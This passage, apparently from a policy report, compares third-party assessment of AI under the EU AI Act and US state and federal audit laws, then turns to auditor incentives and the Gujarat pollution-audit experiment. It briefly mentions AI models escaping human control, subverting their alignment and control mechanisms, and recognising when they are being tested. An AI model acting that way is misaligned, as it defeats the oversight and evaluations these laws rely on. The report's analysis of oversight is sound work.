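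Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI may use that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Omnibus adds that high-risk AI alone does not oblige a manufacturer to choose an outside assessment. It is unclear how the two provisions would apply together if the AI standards are still missing in August 2028, so the first, stricter provision is the safer basis for planning.

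Machinery is now almost entirely outside this scheme, because the Omnibus moved the EU's machinery regulation to a list of laws to which Article 43 does not apply. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws already protect people well enough to limit some of the AI Act's requirements. Until it does, nobody can draw up a final checklist for AI in the products those laws cover.

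### How a member state designates a body

A testing or certification company that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority of the country where it has its registered office. The company describes the procedures and kinds of AI system for which it considers itself competent. The authority checks the company's competence, resources and independence, then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have the same time to object as in the boiler procedure.

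A designation covers only certain kinds of system. The Omnibus added a list of codes to specify them, some for the field of use and some for the technology. Remote biometric identification has one code and machine learning that processes images and video has another, so an assessor of the stadium system would presumably need both. Generative AI and "emerging" technologies, which include AI agents, have separate codes. The codes should prevent a company whose expertise is in spreadsheet data from certifying a face-recognition system, as long as the authorities check each claim of competence properly.

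The Omnibus is also meant to speed up designation for companies that already assess other products. A company can submit one application and go through one joint assessment under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law offers such a procedure. In the meantime, existing notified bodies may assess AI within their own product sectors without designation under the AI Act, if their authority has already checked their independence and competence against some of the Act's criteria. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

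According to a recital, the interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the rules for product AI apply. On that reading, a medical-device body still waiting for designation could not assess AI just as demand was rising. The article itself sets a deadline only for applying, which suggests that a body may continue while its application is pending. The Commission could settle the point in its planned guidelines on the designation procedure.

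The Commission has to publish a list of the bodies designated under the Act and the activities each may carry out. It is uncertain how many bodies have received a designation by late 2026, but several signs suggest that the number is small. The certification company DEKRA announced in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for biometric AI systems, and called itself the first laboratory accredited under the Act. But accreditation alone does not allow a company to issue the Act's certificates.

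Some governments were slow to set up the authorities that designate notified bodies. The Act's rules on these authorities have applied since August 2025, but Germany's implementing law cleared the upper house of parliament only in July 2026, according to a press release from the German association of TÜV inspection companies carried in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026). The association immediately asked for faster work on notification, in which it has a commercial interest because its members hope to sell these assessments. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported similar delays in other member states.

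### Why the deadlines moved

The standards were also late. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The two organisations missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

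EN 18286 changes rather little for the provider of the stadium system, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says, "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 covers how a company manages its work, whereas the choice between internal control and a notified body depends on standards for the system itself, such as those on risk management, data and accuracy.

In the Omnibus, lawmakers attribute the postponement to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities and assessment frameworks. They concluded that keeping the original dates would have raised companies' costs without justification. The requirements for stand-alone systems, which would have applied from 2 August 2026, were postponed by 16 months, and those for product AI by a year.

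This explanation is stronger for biometric systems than for systems such as hiring tools, which never needed a notified body. The shortage of designated bodies was therefore no reason to postpone the requirements for hiring tools. Their providers could have assessed them directly against the Act, although without standards they would have had to guess what counts as sufficient accuracy or adequate human oversight. Without standards, every provider of a biometric system must use a notified body, but few may be available because designations are late. Those bodies also have to judge systems without agreed criteria, which is harder than checking that a provider has followed a standard.

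The new dates are fixed and will not move again automatically if the standards are late a third time. The Commission could instead adopt common specifications, which would give providers the same presumption of conformity as standards. A company that expects to need a notified body in December 2027 should still contact one well before then.

### General-purpose models

Conformity assessment under the Act covers only high-risk AI systems. A general-purpose model, which companies can build into many different systems, therefore never goes through the procedure. If someone uses the model in a hiring tool, only the tool needs a conformity assessment. The model's developer must agree in writing to give the tool's provider the necessary information and technical access.

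The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. But the Act does not require an outsider to do any of the testing.

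That duty comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to testing the models themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Developers that do not sign must still comply with the Act but may show compliance by other means.

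The commitment has two exceptions. Under the first, a signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier model with regard to the risk in question. This should mostly apply to smaller models and minor updates, because a new flagship model is usually more capable than its predecessors. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and capabilities are hard to measure.

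A signatory is also excused if it looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. As with the four-week search that Soder and Oueslati propose, the developer has little reason to search well. The Code also does not require a public authority to confirm that the search failed before the model goes on sale.

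Following the Code also brings a smaller legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to standards, but only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal implementing act, though it must still publish its view of whether the Code is adequate.

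Article 92, which the Omnibus left unchanged, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the developer has not supplied enough information to assess compliance, or when the Office needs to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office can demand access through an API, the interface that other software uses to reach the model, or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf.

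A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The AI Office is potentially more powerful than a notified body because it can demand access to a model and act against one already in use. But a developer can release a model without waiting for the Office to evaluate it, and the Office does not have to evaluate every model.

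The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit then had 36 staff. By October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget process. Outside experts could do some of the work, but staff would still have to choose and supervise them and decide what to do about their findings.

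The Omnibus gave the Office further powers over the AI *systems* it directly supervises. The Office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff, and it may appoint independent external experts and auditors to help monitor compliance. These experts work for the Office, unlike the notified body, the outside organisation that assesses such a system before sale.

### No role for independent researchers

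Under internal control, a researcher has no right to see the provider's file or to comment on it before the system goes on sale. Under Annex VII, the notified body deals only with the provider. It has no duty to invite outside evidence or publish its report, and its staff are bound to secrecy. It sends information about certificates and refusals to authorities and other notified bodies. A researcher who suspects that a certificate is wrong may therefore be unable to find out what the notified body checked.

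Researchers can take part in evaluating models and monitoring systems only if somebody appoints them. The AI Office can appoint them under its own powers, and a signatory of the Code can engage them as external evaluators. The Code also contains commitments on access for outside evaluators after release and on protecting them from retaliation, but these do not give evaluators a role in conformity assessment. The public bodies that protect fundamental rights have a legal right to documentation, which they obtain through the market surveillance authority, but universities, newspapers and campaign groups have no such right.

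Outsiders can still have influence before and after the assessment. Consumer and civil-society groups can help write the standards. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Once a system is on the market, anyone with grounds to believe it breaks the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority or, for the systems it supervises, to the AI Office. A researcher who discovers that the hiring tool rejects older applicants can therefore prompt an investigation, but will usually have to find the evidence without the provider's records.

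## Audits of AI developers in United States law

The EU assigns assessors mainly according to what an AI system is for. American legislators have focused instead on the companies that train the most capable models and the catastrophes those models could cause. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require these companies to hire an outside auditor every year. California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not require any developer to use one. A bipartisan bill in Congress would go further than either state, but it had stalled by late November.

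### What the auditor has to judge

Much of the debate concerns frontier AI frameworks, documents in which developers explain how they look for catastrophic risks in their models and what they do when they find them. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, or judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The risk may be unacceptable even if the developer followed the framework completely.

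Checking promises is much easier. The criteria are in writing, as ISO/IEC's definition of an audit requires, and most of the evidence is in company records, which show whether staff ran the tests and who approved the release. But the developer writes the criteria, which gives it some reason to promise less. For example, one company might promise that biologists will spend three months trying to extract weapons advice from each new model, while another promises an afternoon of automated tests. If the biologists stop after two months and the second company runs its tests, the first company fails its audit and the second passes, even though the first tested its model more thoroughly.

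Having auditors judge the risk itself removes that incentive, but someone must then decide how much risk the public should bear, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Illinois requires auditors to assess only compliance. The federal bill would also require them to assess risk at the largest developers.

### Illinois: an annual compliance audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers it very similar in scope and substance to the California and New York laws, apart from the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, argued in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the state should put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

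The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit duty to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from human control. The definition does not cover a model that gives worse medical advice to some groups of patients, even if it harms many people.

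From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an auditor every year. A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days to comply. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's whole section on frameworks and transparency, so the audit also covers whether the company's public statements about catastrophic risk are true. The section lists ten topics a framework must address, from cybersecurity to the company's internal use of its models, but it sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

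The developer chooses the auditor, and no public authority has to approve the choice. The Act requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, but the developer is the first to judge whether a candidate is competent. The auditor's work must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though hardly any such standards exist for frontier AI. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

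The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer may prohibit the auditor from taking notes or making copies, and may require it to read everything on the company's premises. Because the clause mentions materials but not employees or the models themselves, a developer could argue that its auditor has no right to interview staff or run its own tests.

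The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the names of the audit team, their conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them
- the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed
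- the lead auditor's signature

The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part of the audit. Readers can learn from a description of who can stop a release, and whether anyone listens to them, even if the developer's framework is so weak that substantial compliance with it means little.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

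The Act gives no state body an explicit right to the full report, only to a redacted version on request. Another clause exempts any unredacted report "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to hold one sometimes, but they did not provide a way to demand it. The attorney general might obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the redacted passages might contain the best grounds.

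An unfavorable report has no automatic consequence. The Act sets no deadline for fixing a fault and does not block a model's release. Only the attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. EU fines for developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, can rise with revenue. The Illinois penalties are very small for the largest American developers, so the law will probably influence them mainly through what the auditors' reports make public.

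*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Skadden, describes the Act as part of an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. As a partial remedy, Illinois must designate any federal rules that are substantially equivalent or stricter, including on outside audits, and a developer can then comply with the Illinois law by complying with those rules. Breaking the federal rules would then also violate the Illinois Act. Congress could therefore spare companies a duplicate audit without overriding the state's law.

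### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California's legislators had tried several times to require audits. An earlier version of SB 53, the 2025 law that makes frontier developers publish their frameworks, included an annual audit, and so did bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, no such requirement had become law by July 2026. The committee thought the main obstacle was a lack of rules on who may audit, which standards apply and how auditors are held accountable. Its evidence was the trade associations' letter against AB 1405, so it is doubtful that better rules would have gained the industry's support.

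The state has now written some of those rules. The governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026.

From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to a copy of the law published by the news organisation CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026). These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must pay a fee and supply its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and its standard operating procedure, but it doesn't have to pass a test. The registry must include a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

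Registration is therefore much weaker than accreditation, although the law provides more oversight once an auditor is on the list. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor after giving it notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem.

Registered auditors must be independent of the client. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under audit. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law only forbids individuals to seek or accept one while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply to the client as soon as their part in it ends. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints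 against them.

The auditor gives its report to the client. The report must disclose any material gaps in evidence or access, which should help an honest auditor whose client withheld something. But AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.

The law might unintentionally require researchers, such as a university group, to register if they assess a company's controls on their own initiative. It defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of another party, but its ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person", and its definition of a covered audit does not mention a client. This should have little practical effect because uninvited researchers rarely see internal controls, but the agency could remove the doubt by regulation.

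**Designation as an IVO.** SB 813 creates a higher status, independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted version contains much less than the one the Assembly committee analysed in July, which proposed a commission to write two tiers of standards: a minimum compliance standard, based on existing state law, and an advanced safety standard for systems that go substantially beyond it. The legislature dropped both the commission and the tiers.

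Under the enacted law, the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating IVOs, and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation, by 1 January 2028. It must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so California will not itself set an acceptable level of risk.

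The law expressly does not require any developer to engage an IVO. Earlier versions offered legal protection to developers who volunteered. In one version, certification was a defence against lawsuits over harm from the model. In a later version, certification created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person would have had to rebut. The enacted law keeps only the committee's rule that an audit is relevant but not conclusive in court.

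That change weakens the incentive to hire an IVO, but it is probably right while the tests are so immature. Without it, people injured by a model could find it harder to win compensation because an assessor with unproven methods had approved the model. Developers can still hire an IVO to reassure customers or insurers, but it is hard to predict how many will.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, presented the law as a response to federal inaction. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as a voluntary and flexible framework that takes effect on 1 January. Others expect obligations to follow. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the news service MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". If she is right, the year will mainly involve legislation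 and preparation, because Illinois's audits start in 2028 and California's registration requirement starts in 2029.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broad AI law, the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required every large frontier developer to retain a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to check its compliance and judge whether its safeguards were adequate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

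The frontier provisions became a separate bill in July, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. This bill, H.R. 9925, separates the two tasks. An ordinary auditor checks compliance at large developers, and a licensed IVO judges risk at very large ones. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of 22 July, sets these thresholds for developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations:

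| Category | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI development spending over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must meet both figures. The test covers some developers that the Illinois test does not, such as a start-up that spends $2 billion on training while earning $100 million a year. Spending is probably a better guide than revenue to how capable a company's models are. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be in charge and could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to act again if cheaper training methods let smaller companies build dangerous models.

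#### The compliance audit

The annual audit requirement for large developers copies much of the Illinois wording, with three improvements. The auditor gets access to personnel and systems as well as documents. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer cannot write all of its own criteria. A developer that redacts a published report must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, though the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general get only the redacted version.

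A developer that does not follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The bill does not require these auditors to be licensed.

#### The judgement of risk

A very large developer must also retain an IVO to judge whether its safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the probability and size of both into account. In simplified form, a model passes if

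$$B > p \times H$$

where $B$ is the expected benefit, $p$ the probability of a catastrophe and $H$ the harm it would do. Suppose a model promises $20 billion of benefits and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It passes if the probability is below 2%. An assessor who estimates 1% would approve it and one who estimates 3% would reject it, and no current test can reliably tell those figures apart. The bill also does not say whose benefits count or how to put a value on deaths. A model could pass because its benefits to paying customers outweigh a danger to everyone else.

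This definition states a principle, which the Illinois and California laws do not. But the IVOs would make much of the decision, since each applicant proposes its own methods and metrics. The Under Secretary must approve these and set minimum requirements for assessments, but two licensed IVOs could still reach different conclusions about the same model, and the developer chooses which one to use. The bill has no equivalent of the EU's ban on applying to several assessors at once, although the licensing regulations could add one.

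The reporting procedure gives the developer less control than in Illinois. The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will carry out the recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the developer's plan is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the government its own account, including the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

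The IVO also continues its assessment between reports, and must say within seven days if new information or a change to a model invalidates an earlier favourable finding. This partly addresses the problem of findings going out of date as models change. The requirement also covers models the company uses only internally.

The developer must give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Any security rules the developer imposes must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must disclose any material limit on its access. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general can obtain the full report and its supporting evidence on request. If officials think the developer has redacted too much of the public version, the Under Secretary can review the redactions.

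#### Licences and liability

To get a licence, an applicant must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and show that its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work
- a material change compromises its independence
- models it verified turn out not to have acceptable safeguards
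- new technology has made its methods obsolete
- it has failed to meet its other obligations under the bill

As an exception to the rule about verified models, an IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the fault and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This is a good incentive to report problems, but it may also encourage IVOs to protect themselves with long lists of minor recommendations, which would make the serious ones harder to notice.

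The bill shields IVOs from lawsuits almost completely. If a catastrophe involves a model that a licensed IVO assessed, people who lose property cannot sue the IVO. People who are seriously injured, or the families of those who die, must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Developers and ordinary compliance auditors get no such immunity.

Some protection is arguably reasonable, because a single catastrophe could produce claims far larger than any assessment firm could pay or insure against. But this shield also covers gross carelessness, so only the possible loss of its licence would discourage an IVO from careless work, and that loss might come only after a catastrophe. A cap on damages would preserve more of the incentive to be careful.

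#### What a bad assessment leads to

If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and anyone who wilfully violates an order faces up to ten years in prison. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk.

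The consequences are less clear when a model fails the assessment but the danger is not imminent. The developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations and report what it intends to do, and it can be fined for failing to respond. The bill does not itself require the developer to carry out the recommendations. It leaves the Under Secretary to specify when corrective action is mandatory, so the effect of such a failure would depend heavily on regulations that have not been written.

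#### Overriding state laws

The July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Its override has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft. The bill would probably displace Illinois's audit requirement, although lawyers could argue about whether an obligation already in force counts as "new". California's two laws are more likely to survive because they regulate auditors and do not require developers to hire them.

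Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". His co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, stressed that it targets only a handful of companies. A single national audit would be simpler than several state ones, but a permanent override would also prevent states from correcting the federal scheme if it proved weak. An equivalence rule like the one in Illinois could avoid most of the duplication while leaving states able to do so.

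#### Where the bill stands

In September 2026, House Energy and Commerce Committee chair Brett Guthrie would not commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI proposal and said the vote might not happen until 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By late November, Obernolte and Trahan had released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, with an Office of AI Security inside the Commerce Department. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the delay in Congress mainly to disputes over which committee should lead. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

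### Anthropic's proposals and other states

Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, proposes a review that falls between a compliance audit and an official verdict on risk. The developer writes its own risk report. An independent evaluator reads the unredacted version, gets access to the company's most capable models and asks questions, then publishes a review of the report's rigour, the redactions and the overall estimate of risk. This review would expose a weak argument in the report even if the developer had kept all its promises. The evaluator, rather than the developer, publishes the findings, which is an important advantage over the Illinois law.

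In an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei went further and compared AI models to airliners. He wanted the authorities to block or reverse the release of any model that failed to meet high safety standards.

A draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress was more cautious. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order first and defend it in court afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, which is accurate on these two points.

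In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape regulation for its own benefit. Developers' proposals deserve that suspicion, especially when they determine who may assess the developers. But the government could also use the proposed power to stop training at Amodei's own company, which a company seeking only to make things easier for itself would be unlikely to ask for.

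Other states are still deciding. Virginia set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for a study of IVO licensing. In early December, a Massachusetts Senate provision was still before a conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers' versions of a bill. Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues.

### The schemes side by side

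| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; IVO criteria due by 2028, compulsory registration of auditors from 2029 | Bill | Bill |
| Developers covered | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | None; hiring an auditor or IVO is voluntary | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers |
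| What the assessor judges | Compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency | Controls needed to comply with state law; an IVO can also assess risk | Compliance with the developer's framework | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Who approves the assessor | Nobody | A state agency registers auditors without testing them, and designates IVOs | Nobody | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
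| Who sees the full report | The developer and auditor; no explicit right for the state | The client and auditor | The developer, auditor and Under Secretary | The developer, IVO and Under Secretary; the US attorney general on request |
| What follows a bad result | A possible lawsuit, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Nothing automatic | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the framework | Recommended corrections and a compulsory response; a possible emergency order if the danger is imminent |

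## Qualifying, choosing and paying the assessor

In Illinois, and usually under the EU's notified-body procedure, the developer chooses and pays its own assessor. Other industries have used this arrangement for decades, with some expensive failures.

### Checking competence

Accreditation is the usual test of an assessor's competence. The accreditation body reads the applicant's procedures, interviews staff, reviews past files and watches the applicant carry out a real assessment. It also checks how the applicant handles conflicts of interest. An accreditation covers only specified kinds of work, and the accreditation body returns regularly to check that the quality has not declined.

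Firms that certify AI management systems have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, since July 2025. Its requirements add to those of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers, according to a summary by the British standards body, *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (BSI, 2025). Accreditors can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025). ISO's published contents list (2025) includes requirements on conflicts of interest, liability, outside experts, outsourcing, appeals and the withdrawal of certificates. Staff need both generic and specific technical competence.

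The standard also has a binding annex on audit time. This may be one of its more useful parts, because it makes it harder for a certifier to undercut its competitors with a cursory audit.

An accredited certifier has shown that it can audit a company's procedures, but testing a frontier model takes other skills. The tester has to draw out the model's best performance, notice when the model seems to recognise a test, and judge whether a laboratory protocol the model has written would work. Brundage and colleagues want audit teams to combine expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance, if necessary through subcontracting or consortia. Because the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing) depend on the testers' skill, as they also note, a weak team's failure to find problems is little evidence that there are none.

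Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. The programme could use proficiency tests like those for testing laboratories, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and compare their results. An accreditor could give each candidate a model with a deliberately hidden fault and see who finds it. This would measure skill directly, but only at finding the kinds of fault the organisers thought to plant.

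### A small field with overlapping funders

Probably a few dozen organisations at most can assess a frontier model in depth, including government institutes and specialist consultancies, though nobody keeps an official count. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, but they include CDT, which works mainly on policy (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for its first "embedded assessments", in which outsiders work inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

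Each assessment also takes a lot of staff time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control mechanisms. That is two person-years of work on one risk at one company. Auditing every large developer annually, and covering cybersecurity and biological weapons as well, would require many times as many people.

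Much of the money comes from philanthropy. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can with its resources and has long funded work on AI risk. The co-founder of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme of a philanthropic adviser. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026, is led by Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams.

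Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel if oil companies' investors funded the oil industry's inspectors. That is a fair point about public trust, but a map of connections does not show that anyone softened a finding, and Bak-Coleman says the argument is about the structure rather than individual conduct. Banning everyone who has worked at a frontier developer would also exclude people who know where to look for problems and make a small field much smaller.

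### When the client chooses and pays

A developer doesn't have to bribe an assessor to get a lenient report. It can simply hire somebody else next year. An assessor that understands this has a reason to be lenient, and the temptation is strong when

$$p \times F > d \times L$$

where $F$ is the profit it expects from future work for the client, $p$ is how much a bad report raises the chance of losing that work, $d$ is the chance that somebody exposes a misleading report, and $L$ is what exposure would cost the assessor. Suppose $F$ is $2 million, $p$ is 50% and $L$ is $5 million. Leniency then pays unless the chance of exposure is above 20%. Most assessors also care about telling the truth, so this measures temptation and does not predict behaviour.

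The best evidence on how assessors respond to the way they are chosen and paid comes from factories in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to commission an environmental audit every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

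On paper, the system already had good safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

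The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff of engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
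- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

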